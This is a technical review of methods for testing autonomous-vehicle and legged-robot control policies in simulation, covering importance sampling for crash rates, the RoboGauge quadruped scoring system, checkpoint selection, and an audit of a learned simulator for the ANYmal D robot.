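Feng and colleagues keep the weights under control by changing very little of the traffic's natural behaviour. At each moment, a formula estimates the danger to the test car over roughly the next second and identifies the most threatening background car and manoeuvre. The network sets only the probability that this car makes this manoeuvre. The car's other actions keep their natural probabilities relative to one another, and all other cars drive naturally. Suppose a cut-in has a natural probability of 1 in 10,000 and the network raises it to 1 in 10. The weight is multiplied by 0.001 if the cut-in happens and by 1.11 if it doesn't.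 When the network does not intervene, the weight does not change.

During training, a run without a crash scores zero, and a run with a crash receives a penalty that grows with its weight. Feng and colleagues derived this penalty from the variance of the crash estimate, so a better score means a more precise test. The network improves its score by raising the probability of manoeuvres that lead to crashes, because this lowers the weights of the runs that crash.

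Crashes are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning gets almost no useful signal. The "dense" method removes every moment when no action by the background cars would change the expected outcome, then treats the remaining moments as consecutive. The removed moments contribute only noise to the training signal. Feng and colleagues prove that dropping them leaves the signal's average unchanged and cannot increase its variance. Under an assumption they consider valid early in training, the variance is proportional to the share of moments kept.

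The Michigan study compared dense learning with ordinary reinforcement learning on a simpler task, in which the network controlled the eight cars nearest the test car and earned points only for causing crashes. Dense learning discarded 99.3% of the time steps and learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning got stuck at the start of training. In one of the crashes, three cars boxed the test car in.

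The method removes moments only from the training data. In the test, the car drives the whole route, and the weights correct for the extra danger. Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that the estimate agrees on average with plain simulation of the same traffic. An estimate can be unbiased in this sense even if that traffic doesn't resemble traffic on a real road.

If the network generates its own training runs, it may never try an action that is likely to lead to a crash, and it can lower its penalty by avoiding crashes that are hard to evaluate. When Feng and colleagues trained it this way, crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate. They fixed this by collecting the training data under a fixed rule, in which the most threatening car makes its dangerous manoeuvre with a probability of 1%.

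### What the speed-up figures mean

The study's main claim is that testing became 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The table shows how many runs it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence.

| Setting | Plain simulation of natural traffic | Trained background cars | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
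| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.91 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Physical car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
| Physical car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

In pure simulation, the gain was between about 940 and 2,370 times. The figure of 100,000 comes only from the two test tracks, where nobody drove the millions of plain runs used for comparison. Reaching this level of precision takes about 30/*P* plain runs, where *P* is the probability of a crash in one run.

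For the 400-metre highway, Feng and colleagues also ran plain simulation about 234 million times. The crash rate was 1.58 per ten million runs, or about 37 crashes in total. The weighted results matched those from plain simulation within the precision of the test, including crash types and speed differences at impact. But 37 crashes are only enough to estimate the rate to within about 27% at 90% confidence, so this check could easily miss a bias of 10%.

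With the trained background cars, the test car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs. If all those crashes had carried equal weight, about 9,400 runs would have been enough. Because the weights were uneven, the test took 91,000, about ten times as many. These counts leave out the simulation needed to train the network. The same training can be used to test several policies, since testing a second driving model against the same background cars, without retraining, still gave a speed-up of about 1,000.

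The track tests used a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car drove a 4-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility and an urban course at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. The traffic around it existed only in a simulator, which sent the virtual cars' positions to the Lincoln by radio. The tests therefore included real steering, braking and communication delays, but they could not reveal a camera or lidar failure.

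Feng and colleagues also used a simpler traffic model for these tests, because the full model would have required around 10,000 loops. The increase from 1,000 to 100,000 therefore can't be attributed to using a physical car, and a developer who needs realistic traffic should expect a figure closer to the lower one. Even so, driving a few thousand loops on a track is feasible, unlike driving 20 million.

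The study varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road but left weather and light for later work. It estimated one crash rate per setting, so it did not map an operating envelope.

### The 2026 follow-up

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose a test that an independent body could run on any company's car. Several of them worked on the 2023 study, but they base the test on the group's 2021 method. That method uses a hand-written formula to decide how much to favour dangerous manoeuvres, so the test does not depend on dense learning.

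Liu and colleagues' main addition is to the traffic model. Recordings of ordinary driving contain so few crashes that a model fitted to them can get the crash rate wrong, so the researchers give each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They then adjust the chances of different human errors until the mix of crash types resembles the mix in real crash statistics.

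Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, report that simulated human drivers at Mcity crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match is limited evidence that the simulation is realistic, because the simulated errors had been tuned to crash statistics. The researchers had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speed and waiting times at lights.

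They then tested Autoware.Universe, a newer version of Autoware, on about 3,500 simulated laps. It crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The test also exposed a fault that made the car freeze at a small roundabout when another vehicle edged in at a particular position. Autoware's developers fixed this fault. A policy that crashes this often hardly needs importance sampling, because about 10,000 miles of plain simulation would have measured its crash rate to within 30%. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how the method performs on a policy that rarely crashes.

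The result also differs greatly from the 2023 one. By the 30/*P* rule, the 21 million plain runs in the table correspond to only about 1.4 crashes per million runs on the urban track. The two results don't contradict each other, because the software and the traffic model had both changed. But they show that a crash rate means little without the exact software version and traffic model that produced it.

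Liu and colleagues also drove a physical Lincoln running Autoware.Universe for several laps among virtual traffic. It crashed there too, which is consistent with the simulation, but they report no physical crash rate to compare. They again bypassed the car's perception system, and they name the sim-to-real gap as one of the most significant challenges. In a separate set of staged encounters, a Tesla using its Full Self-Driving software passed all ten physical trials. Even if those trials had been a random sample, ten passes would only show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 26%.

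### When the proposal misses a type of crash

Importance sampling can give a precise estimate that is much too low if the proposal distribution leaves out some kinds of crash. Suppose the true crash probability is 1 in a million per run, with cut-ins contributing 0.4 in a million and other drivers running red lights contributing 0.6 in a million. Under the proposal distribution, one run in ten ends in a cut-in crash, each with a weight of 0.000004, but no driver ever runs a red light. After 10,000 runs, the estimate will be close to 0.4 in a million, with a relative standard error of 3%. The true probability is two and a half times as high, and more runs will reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate.

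This example breaks the rule that *q* must allow every crash that *p* allows. But a proposal that obeys the rule can still give a poor estimate. Suppose the proposal produces red-light crashes only once in a million runs, and each has a weight of 0.6. About 99 out of 100 campaigns of 10,000 runs will contain none and give the same low figure. The remaining campaign will contain one, and its estimate will be about 60 times the true value. The average over all campaigns is correct, so the method is still unbiased, but the developer runs only one campaign and will probably get the low figure.

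The usual warning signs don't help here. Corso and colleagues recommend looking for large weights or a small effective sample size, the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative. In the 99 campaigns without a red-light crash, every crash has the same small weight, so neither sign appears.

*Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) offers a partial remedy by including natural traffic in the proposal. If a tenth of the runs come from *p* and the rest from *q*, no weight can exceed 10, so the variance is finite. The mixture guarantees that a red-light crash is possible, but the natural runs would produce one only about once in 17 million runs of the whole campaign.

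Mixing in a second proposal aimed at red-light running works much better. If each type of crash then occurs in 5% of runs, 10,000 runs estimate the full crash rate of one in a million to within about 3%. The tester has to know that red-light running matters, though. Falsification helps here because a search can discover a type of crash, which the tester can then add to the proposal. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) tries to improve coverage by searching in a transformed version of the scenario space, and tests this on simulated racing cars and aircraft. No such method can rule out a type of crash that nobody has thought of and no search has found.

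### When the traffic model is wrong

An error in *p* biases plain simulation and importance sampling equally. Suppose a close cut-in occurs in 1 in 1,000 runs of the traffic model, and the policy crashes in 1 in 1,000 of those cut-ins. The simulated crash probability is then one in a million. If real drivers cut in like this three times as often, the real probability is three in a million. The estimate is too low by a factor of three, even with a perfect proposal and an error bar 3% wide.

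Small errors can also multiply. If a crash requires three unlikely actions in a row, and the model underestimates the probability of each by 20%, its estimate of the crash's probability will be about half the real value (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

Crash records reveal such errors slowly, so developers can also check near misses. If the model predicts 100 close cut-ins in a given amount of traffic, chance would move the actual count by about ten either way, so a count of 300 from roadside sensors would show that the model predicts too few. CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* describes a source of suitable recordings, sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit that track the speed and direction of cars and pedestrians. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) proposes using near misses, and simulated variations in which they end differently, to make crash estimates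 more precise.

In the 2023 study, Feng and colleagues compared near misses in their accelerated test with those in plain simulation, using gaps and times to collision. This comparison tests *q* against *p*, but only road data can test *p* itself. Even a good match on near misses would not show how often a real driver fails to recover from one.

When better traffic data arrive, the tester can often reuse the old runs. If the new data change *p* to *p′*, the tester can update the estimate without further simulation by replacing each weight with *p′*(x)/*q*(x), provided the policy is the same and *q* covered the relevant scenarios well. Reweighting can also test a range of assumptions with little extra compute. If close cut-ins could be anywhere from one to three times as common as the model assumes, the developer should report a crash probability of one to three in a million, however small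 the sampling error is.

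## Choosing a quadruped policy with a second simulator: RoboGauge

The important assumptions in simulating a walking robot concern contact, friction and motors. A developer can change many of them at once by running the policy in a different physics engine, which roboticists call sim-to-sim testing. Wu, Guo and colleagues used this approach to build a scoring system called RoboGauge, described in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026). They trained policies for the Unitree Go2, a small commercial quadruped, in the Isaac Gym simulator and scored them in another simulator, MuJoCo. For each training method, they put the highest-scoring policy through further tests, including some on the physical robot.

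### What a second engine can expose

Wu and colleagues trained their policy with 8,192 simulated robots in parallel, on terrain that became harder as the policy improved. The policy uses joint sensors and an inertial sensor but no camera. It contains a mixture of experts (MoE), a group of small networks combined by another network, which weights their outputs according to the robot's recent sensor readings.

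During long training, a policy can adapt to errors in its simulator, so a good result there is weak evidence about how the physical robot will perform. Isaac Gym gives up some physical accuracy for speed. In *SKooP* (2026), policies trained in Isaac Gym to make a quadruped walk on its hind legs were then run in MuJoCo. By default, Isaac Gym gives the motors' rotors no rotational inertia, and using this setting in MuJoCo caused failures. With some inertia added, the robot stayed up. Its squared error in turning speed was still 1.8 to 3.2 times as large as in Isaac Gym, although it followed linear speed commands slightly better.

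Such a disagreement shows that a result depends on the engine, but not which engine is right. In *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran one policy in both engines and on a physical Unitree B1, a larger quadruped with an arm on its back. With the arm held low, the robot's turning speed oscillated persistently in Isaac Gym. In MuJoCo it moved smoothly, but its feet slid while it stood still. The researchers attribute the sliding to unrealistic grip, and changing a contact setting nearly eliminated it. The physical robot had no persistent oscillation with the arm low. It did shake with the arm high, although both engines had given about the same velocity errors for the high and middle arm positions.

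Two engines can therefore agree and both be wrong. A developer who builds both simulations from the same description of the robot will copy any error in its mass into both. If the ground is hard in both, neither will reveal a problem with soft ground. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) describes humanoid policies trained with domain randomization. The robot walked on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor with these policies, but it fell with every one of them on a gym mat six centimetres thick.

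Some failures have little to do with the physics of walking. In *Around the World*, Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong (2026) replayed a policy for a 270-gram quadruped in two other simulators before putting it on the robot. When they dropped or threw the physical robot, it resumed walking in 24 of 30 trials. The causes of the six failures included a motor shutting off from excess current, a dislodged battery contact and a slipped drive belt, none of which a standard physics engine models.

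### How RoboGauge scores a policy

1. RoboGauge has seven terrain configurations: flat ground, waves, obstacles, and slopes and stairs in both directions. All except flat ground have ten difficulty levels. At level 10, slopes reach 29.7°, steps are 23 cm high and obstacles are 28 cm high.
2. Each terrain comes in nine versions, with friction coefficients from 0.2 to 1.0. The lowest three are outside the training range, which started at 0.5. Wu and colleagues also list payload, motor delay and sensor noise among the things they vary.
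3. For each terrain and friction, a binary search looks for the highest level the policy can pass. The robot has to reach a target position within a time limit, in at least 80% of runs. If it passes, the search tries a higher level, and if it fails, a lower one.
4. At the highest level passed, L, the program measures how well the robot moves while following demanding commands, such as top speed, sudden stops and diagonal motion. There are eight metrics, each scaled from 0 to 1: errors in linear and turning speed, motor power, joint limits, sideways tilt, smoothness of the motor torques, balance, and the margin before the feet slip. Only the worst half of the results for each kind of command count.
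5. A weighted geometric mean combines the metrics into a quality score, Q. Metrics of task completion count double.
6. The score for that terrain and friction is S = 0.09(L − 1) + 0.19Q. The final score is the average of S over the nine frictions and then over the seven terrains.

A geometric mean multiplies the metrics together, so one very poor metric lowers Q sharply. Under the formula for S, a policy can also make up for lower difficulty with higher quality. A policy that climbs 20 cm steps (level 7) badly, with a Q of 0.4, scores 0.616, while one that climbs 19 cm steps well, with a Q of 0.9, scores 0.621.

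RoboGauge emphasizes bad results only when combining scores across commands. It takes an ordinary average across frictions and terrains, so a policy can score well overall despite a very low score on the slipperiest surface.

### The terrain map

The levels are more useful than the final score for deciding where a robot can go. Combining six graded terrains with nine frictions gives 54 entries, each showing the highest level passed. For example, a 7 for climbing stairs at a friction of 0.4 means the robot managed 20 cm steps on a fairly slippery surface. An operator who knows a building's steps and floor can look up the nearest entry.

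Binary search fills in this map quickly, since finding one of ten levels takes at most four tests. But it works only if difficulty is monotonic, meaning that a policy that passes one level would also pass every easier one. Suppose a robot slips on 17 cm steps (level 4) because its stride puts its feet on their edges, but on higher steps it shortens its stride and lands safely. If the search starts at level 5, the robot passes there and at level 8, then fails at level 9. The search reports level 8, or 21 cm, without testing 17 cm, a common height for indoor steps.

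Physical robots behave irregularly. Digit fell after one ram impact and recovered from a harder one. The B1 was steadiest with its arm in the middle position, so a search that used arm height as a scale of difficulty would have given misleading results. Testing all ten levels with five runs each would take 2,700 runs for the whole map, compared with at most 1,080 for binary search. The extra 1,620 simulated runs are worth doing for a final check before deployment, but Wu and colleagues wanted quick feedback during training.

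### Five runs per level

According to the paper's main text, each judgement is based on five runs with different random seeds. The text requires a success rate above 80%, so all five runs would have to pass, but a diagram of the method has "≥ 80%", which would allow four passes. An appendix mentions three seeds instead of five.

| Result at one level | Success rate it supports, at 95% confidence |
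|---|---|
| 3 out of 3 | At least 37% |
| 4 out of 5 | At least 34% |
| 5 out of 5 | At least 55% |
| 14 out of 14 | At least 80% |

Five runs are too few to show that a policy succeeds 80% of the time. If four passes are enough, a policy that succeeds in only half its runs at a level will still pass that level 19% of the time. But a policy with a true success rate of 90% at level 5 has an 8% chance of failing the test there, and the search then moves down and never tries the higher levels. Across 54 searches, a few such mistakes are likely. They partly cancel out in the final score, but each one leaves a wrong entry in the map.

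Even a well-measured 80% success rate would be too low to define an operating envelope for most uses, because a robot that fails on one staircase in five is not ready to work in a building. The map shows roughly where the policy's limits are. A developer could use it to choose a lower level for each entry and test the policy there against a stricter tolerance. For a 1% failure tolerance, the zero-failure rule requires 299 runs without a failure per entry, or about 16,000 for all 54, which is feasible in a simulator.

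### Physical tests

Wu and colleagues compared their policy with three published training methods, CTS, HIM and DreamWaQ, and with the learned controller that Unitree supplies with the Go2. They trained each method, including their own, three times and kept the policy with the highest RoboGauge score.

| Controller | RoboGauge score | Survived sideways pulls of 80–100 N | Tile stairs, 15.5 cm steps | Climbed 30 cm obstacle |
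|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoE policy | 0.671 | 18/20 | 85/85 | 17/20 |
| CTS | 0.579 | 11/20 | 18/85 | 0/20 |
| HIM | 0.538 | 8/20 | 24/85 | 0/20 |
| DreamWaQ | 0.505 | 7/20 | 12/85 | 0/20 |
| Unitree's own | Not scored | 5/20 | 85/85 | 0/20 |

The stair figures probably do not come from 85 separate trials. Wu and colleagues write that their robot completed "the 85 steps" 17 seconds faster than Unitree's controller, so 18/85 may mean that the robot failed after 18 steps. The zero-failure rule does not apply to steps in a single climb because they are not independent.

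The obstacle result is the clearest success. The MoE policy climbed the obstacle in 17 of 20 attempts, which supports a success rate of at least 66%, and no other controller climbed it once. The simulated scores are consistent with this result. Since Q is between 0 and 1, CTS's obstacle score of 0.521 means its average limit is between about 16 and 21 cm. The limits for HIM and DreamWaQ are lower, while the MoE policy's is at least 24 cm. But the physical obstacle was higher than the simulated test's maximum of 28 cm. A better check of the map would use obstacles just below and just above each policy's predicted limit.

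The other demonstrations have less evidence behind them. The paper reports a 100% success rate outdoors on surfaces including sand, ice and slopes, but it doesn't give the number of trials, so the rate may come from only a few runs. The project page also shows the robot on snow and cobblestones. RoboGauge has no soft terrain, so success on snow and sand is encouraging for the policy but doesn't test the score's predictions. Indoors, the robot averaged 1.53 m/s on a 30° wooden slope and 1.31 m/s on a short set of wooden stairs. The paper doesn't give trial counts for these runs either.

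The robot also reached 4.01 m/s on an eight-metre runway, but with a separate policy trained on flat ground with different reward weights. RoboGauge scored the multi-terrain policy only at commanded speeds of up to 2 m/s.

### Does a higher score mean a better robot?

To check the metrics, Wu and colleagues chose a policy that had done well in training but badly on the robot. They used motion-capture cameras to measure the robot's performance on flat ground and 10 cm stairs. MuJoCo's turning scores were much closer to the robot's than those from Isaac Gym, the training simulator. On the stairs, the robot scored 0.27 for following turning commands, compared with 0.25 in MuJoCo and 0.57 in Isaac Gym, so a developer who checked only Isaac Gym would have missed the problem.

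For linear speed, MuJoCo was less accurate than Isaac Gym, with an average error of 0.087 against 0.022. MuJoCo's predictions were too low in all four tests, which is the safer direction for an error. The comparison covers six of the eight metrics. The other two, balance and slip margin, were not in the paper's first version and have not been checked against physical tests.

A simulator that matches one policy's physical measurements may still rank several policies in the wrong order. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), for instance, ranking a set of learned simulators by short-term prediction error put them partly in reverse order. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends rank measures for choosing between policies. Spearman's correlation is 1 if the simulated and physical orders are identical, about 0 if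 they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. *SimFoundry* (2026) also uses mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this measure finds the largest physical performance gap to any policy that the simulator wrongly ranked above or below it, then averages these gaps. Swapping policies that succeed 90% and 88% of the time therefore raises the measure much less than swapping policies that succeed 90% and 30% of the time.

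Wu and colleagues calculate neither measure, but their results allow a rough check. RoboGauge and the pull test rank the four scored policies in the same order, a Spearman correlation of 1. On the stairs, CTS and HIM swap places, which lowers the correlation to 0.8. A random ordering of four policies would match perfectly one time in 24, and the differences between 11, 8 and 7 survivals out of 20 are too small to establish an order. The scores are also not strictly comparable, because HIM and DreamWaQ received speed commands of up to 1 m/s and the other two up to 2 m/s.

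The evidence shows only that RoboGauge gave the highest score to a policy that was clearly the best of the four. It does not show that the score can choose between similar policies, such as the three training runs of one method. Showing that would require putting high- and low-scoring runs of the same method through the same physical tests, and the paper reports no such comparison. Three variants of the MoE design scored between 0.640 and 0.652, but the paper has no physical results for them. According to the project page, the metrics can "partially predict" physical performance.

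### Late checkpoints of a humanoid policy

Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, tested similar policies on a physical robot. During training, developers save copies of a policy, called checkpoints. Late in training the reward levels off but keeps fluctuating, so many checkpoints look about equally good, and developers often choose one by trial and error. Khor and Weng trained a walking policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid in Isaac Gym and took 13 checkpoints from two training runs. They ranked the checkpoints by average reward while the physical robot stepped in place, then compared this ranking with several rankings from simulation.

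Training reward correlated negatively with the policies' ranking on the physical robot. The correlations for ordinary and adversarial MuJoCo tests were both below 0.25, which is indistinguishable from no relationship with only 13 policies. Changing the physics engine therefore did little to identify the best checkpoint.

Their alternative is a pessimistic estimate. Let q(s) be how often the robot is in state *s* in simulation, and ψ(s) the reward there. The method looks for another distribution, ρ, that makes the average reward as low as possible without moving too far from *q*:

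minimise Σ ψ(s)·ρ(s), subject to Σ ρ(s)²/q(s) − 1 ≤ k

A larger *k* allows for a bigger difference between simulation and reality. Ranking the checkpoints by this estimate raised the correlation to as much as 0.55, but only with the best value of *k*, which a developer could not have identified without the physical results.

The pessimistic estimate doesn't always rank policies at least as well as the plain simulated average, although Khor and Weng also present a proof that it does. Suppose the simulator is perfect, and one policy earns a reward of 1 in 90% of states and 0 in the rest, while another always earns 0.8. The plain averages, 0.9 and 0.8, rank them correctly. With *k* = 1, the pessimistic estimates are 0.6 for the first policy and 0.8 for the second, which reverses the order. The method is better understood as a way to favor consistent policies, which may often be sensible when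 the simulator is inaccurate.

In a second experiment, five checkpoints walked over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees, while the simulation replaced these objects with random forces on the feet and ankles. With a reward that combined stability, posture and efficiency, the simulated and physical rankings matched exactly. With a reward for stability alone, the correlation was −0.3, and the pessimistic estimate raised it to as much as 0.9. The accuracy of the simulated ranking therefore depended on what the testers measured. RoboGauge's score depends on similar choices, including the weights of 0.09 and 0.19.

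RoboGauge tests policies on hard terrain, where they differ more than when stepping in place, so the G1 result doesn't refute it. But choosing among three runs of one method is more like the G1 problem than like telling the MoE policy from DreamWaQ. The highest of several noisy scores also tends to overestimate performance, so it needs a statistical correction before anyone uses it as an estimate.

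Results from robots that handle objects are mixed as well. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), simulated and physical success generally rose and fell together across checkpoints. One toy-packing policy peaked after 5,000 training steps in both simulation and physical tests, and had declined sharply by 7,000. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compares three policies on a G1, with ten physical trials per task. The simulator identified the best policy overall, but reversed the order of the other two on one task.

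A cautious developer would use the simulated score to make a shortlist, then choose from it using physical trials. *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) proposes this two-stage selection for a quadruped's power consumption. Wu and colleagues do not report how much physical testing RoboGauge saved, but their trial counts allow a rough estimate. Running the pull and obstacle tests on all 12 trained policies would have taken 480 trials, while testing the four selected ones took 160. Testing a shortlist of two per method would have taken 320, and would also have shown whether the policy with the higher simulated score performed better on the physical robot.

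## When the simulator is itself a neural network: an audit on the ANYmal D

MuJoCo and Isaac Gym are hand-built. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, built a learned simulator for the ANYmal D, a version of the quadruped that the adversarial search had toppled. They trained walking policies inside it and ran them on physical robots without further training. These policies followed speed commands just as well as those trained in a conventional simulator, and both averaged a tracking reward of 0.90.

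In November 2026, Joyjeet Singh, an independent researcher, published *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, a detailed test of this system. The paper is mainly about training policies, but several of its results matter for finding a policy's operating envelope with a learned simulator.

### How small errors grow

The simulator describes the robot's state with 45 numbers, including the body's speed, the direction of gravity, and the angle, speed and torque of each joint. The network takes the last 32 states and joint commands as input and predicts the state a fiftieth of a second later. The simulator adds this prediction to the history, the policy chooses the next joint commands, and the network predicts again. After 32 steps, every state in the network's input is one of its own predictions.

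Suppose each prediction adds a new error ε and multiplies the existing error by *a*. After *n* steps, the total error is

eₙ = ε · (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹) = ε · (aⁿ − 1) / (a − 1)

If *a* is 0.95, the error levels off at 20 times ε. If *a* is 1.05, it reaches about 2,600 times ε after 100 steps, which is two seconds of walking. Real networks are less regular, but they can also amplify or damp their errors. The errors can carry the robot into states missing from the training data, where the next prediction is worse.

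One remedy is to keep simulated runs short, as Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*. Short runs don't help a tester much, because a ten-second walking test takes 500 steps. Li and colleagues instead trained the network on its own predictions, eight steps at a time. The usual alternative, teacher forcing, supplies the true recorded state before every prediction, so training never exposes the network to its own errors.

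### How Singh tested the simulator

Singh first rebuilt the network and checked that its outputs, training losses and gradients matched the released code exactly. This ruled out a faulty copy as the cause of later differences. The comparison also helped expose a bug in the released evaluation script, which fed in each joint command one step late, raising the one-step error by 55%.

The released data are ten episodes from a physics simulator, totaling 200 seconds of walking. The robot trots on flat ground, follows about twenty speed commands and never falls. Singh trained 101 versions of the network on these episodes, made 200 compressed copies, and trained 38 simulators with other architectures. Singh also tested the network that Li and colleagues had released, which was apparently trained on about 750 times as much data.

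For the main tests, Singh committed a decision rule to version control before taking the measurements. Each rule set a threshold and allowed the verdict "not settled". No outside body recorded when these rules were committed. Singh did not count overlapping stretches of walking as separate evidence, which left only 20 independent forecasts of 7.4 seconds each.

To judge policies, Singh built a model of the robot in MuJoCo and fitted its motors to the recorded torques. Li and colleagues' own released policy had to walk in this model before Singh would use it, and it fell in only 1 of 80 episodes. Each time step then earned a score of

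exp( −[ (speed error)² + (turning error)² ] / 0.25 )

with zero for every step after a fall. The released policy averages 0.942 and a robot that stands still averages 0.069. Singh introduced this score after noticing that an earlier measure had ranked two simulators third and fourth out of nine, although their policies never moved.

### Accuracy at one step and at 368

The table shows how three of Singh's results change with forecast length. "Skill" is a simulator's advantage over assuming that the robot's state stays the same.

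| Measurement | 1 step (0.02 s) | 100 steps (2 s) | 368 steps (7.4 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error with teacher forcing, relative to training on the network's own predictions | 0.90 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Skill left after removing 30% of the network's weights | 90% | 39% | −41% |
| Factor needed to make the uncertainty estimate cover 68% of outcomes | 6.6 | 31 | 42 |

On all ten held-out episodes, training on the network's own predictions gave more accurate results 368 steps ahead than teacher forcing did, which confirms the original paper's central claim. Teacher forcing was slightly better one step ahead. A developer who checked only one-step predictions would therefore choose the worse training method and approve a damaged network.

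This is because the training method affects whether the network's errors grow or shrink. In networks trained one step ahead, a small error grew at a rate of 0.61 per second, or about 3.4-fold over two seconds. In those trained eight steps ahead, it shrank to about 42% of its original size. But damping errors doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a simulator can still settle on the wrong motion. The released network was accurate even though it amplified small errors.

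Over two seconds, even the better method's simulators misplaced the robot by an average of 0.51 metres out of 1.5 metres travelled. Assuming that the robot kept its last measured speed gave a smaller error of 0.45 metres.

### Uncertainty with the right order and the wrong size

A simulator with a reliable estimate of its own error would be useful even where it was inaccurate, because the tester could discard those results. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, gave the network five output heads, each of which predicts the next state. The spread between the heads, *u*, is the uncertainty estimate. During training, the policy's reward *r* becomes

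r − λ·u

so that the policy avoids states where the heads disagree. If λ was too small, policies earned high rewards in the learned simulator and then failed when Li and colleagues tested them on the true dynamics. If it was too large, the policies became overly cautious.

In the released network, Singh found a Spearman correlation of 0.90 between this spread and the actual error after 100 steps. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with about 68% for a calibrated estimate. If the average correction factor applied to body tilt, a spread of 0.5° after two seconds should be about 15°. These figures may make the network look better than it is, because it may have been trained on the same episodes.

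The heads disagree too little partly because they share 89% of their parameters. The simulator also feeds the average of their predictions back to all five, which keeps their forecasts from drifting apart. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%. A separate correction factor for each forecast length brought it close to 68%. But even with this correction, the 95% range at 100 steps covered only 84% of outcomes. Large errors were still more common than predicted, and those matter most in a safety test.

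Each head also predicts its own noise level, σ. The released code trains it by drawing a random value around the prediction μ and comparing it with the true value *y*. The expected squared error is

(μ − y)² + σ²

which is smallest when σ is zero, however noisy the data are. This estimate therefore shrinks throughout training and carries almost no information about noise.

A tester could use the spread between heads to decide which conditions to test physically first, but not as a safety margin without recalibration. Singh also tried to detect bad predictions during a run by checking whether joint angles and speeds were physically consistent, but this worked no better than chance.

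### Better predictions and worse policies

Singh trained policies in 33 simulators and then ran them in the MuJoCo model. Two policies trained in the released network scored 0.61 and 0.57, but still fell in about a third of episodes, probably because Singh could only train them briefly on a laptop. Policies trained in three rebuilt simulators fell in every episode, although they had earned about twice as much reward in training as a policy trained in the released network.

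More data did not solve the problem. Singh generated 6 million state transitions in MuJoCo and trained new simulators on them. One predicted the MuJoCo robot better than the released network did at 1, 8 and 100 steps. Yet Li and colleagues' policy, which almost never fell in MuJoCo, fell in 39% of runs inside this simulator and in none inside the released network. Singh traced part of the failure to poor scaling of the data and too little training, so the result is weak evidence of what a well-built simulator could do with 6 million transitions.

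Singh's next experiment avoided those mistakes by fine-tuning copies of the released network on MuJoCo data in small steps. All 18 copies predicted the MuJoCo robot better than the original did at one and eight steps ahead. But 13 of them failed, meaning that most of the policies they produced scored below 0.15. All eight copies fine-tuned for 20 or 80 steps at the original learning rate failed.

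Singh then ranked these copies and the original by how well their policies walked. Ranking them by error at eight steps instead gave a partly reversed order, with a correlation of about −0.4. For error at 100 steps, the correlation was +0.16, but its 95% interval ran from −0.34 to +0.65. The registered main tests ended as "not settled".

Running Li and colleagues' policy inside each simulator worked much better. The policy's tracking reward there correlated with the walking scores at 0.79, and the disagreement between the heads during the same runs correlated with them at 0.84. The check also saves time, since training a single policy took around two hours. But it was a secondary test, and all 19 simulators derive from one network, so the check may only measure how much each one differs from the simulator that suited the trusted policy. A team building its first simulator may not have a trusted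 policy.

Nobody knows why the more accurate copies gave worse policies. The evidence comes from one author's tests of one robot and one gait on flat ground, using simulated data and no hardware. It doesn't invalidate Li and colleagues' success on physical robots, but it does show that low prediction error is not enough to approve a learned simulator for training.

### What a recording without falls means for testing

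Training a policy requires a more accurate simulator than testing a finished policy does, because training favours whatever earns a reward, including simulator errors that help the robot. The failed policies reached states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than the trusted policy did. A policy trained elsewhere has not adapted to the network's errors, so the 13 failed copies might still give accurate results for it. Singh did not test this, because the audit compared simulators rather than several independent policies in one simulator.

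The missing falls are a problem for testing too. When Singh ran the failed policies inside the rebuilt simulators that had produced them, at most one of 512 episodes (0.2%) ended in a predicted fall. One fall in 512 episodes gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.9% on the fall rate, so these policies would have passed a test that allowed a 1% fall rate, even though they fell in all 80 episodes in MuJoCo.

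This is an extreme case of false confidence, because the policies had adapted to the simulators. But Singh also gave the networks the true states leading up to falls in MuJoCo, which removed the accumulated error. The rebuilt networks predicted between 0% and 12% of falls that were less than 0.2 seconds away. The released network missed all eight falls of its own policy.

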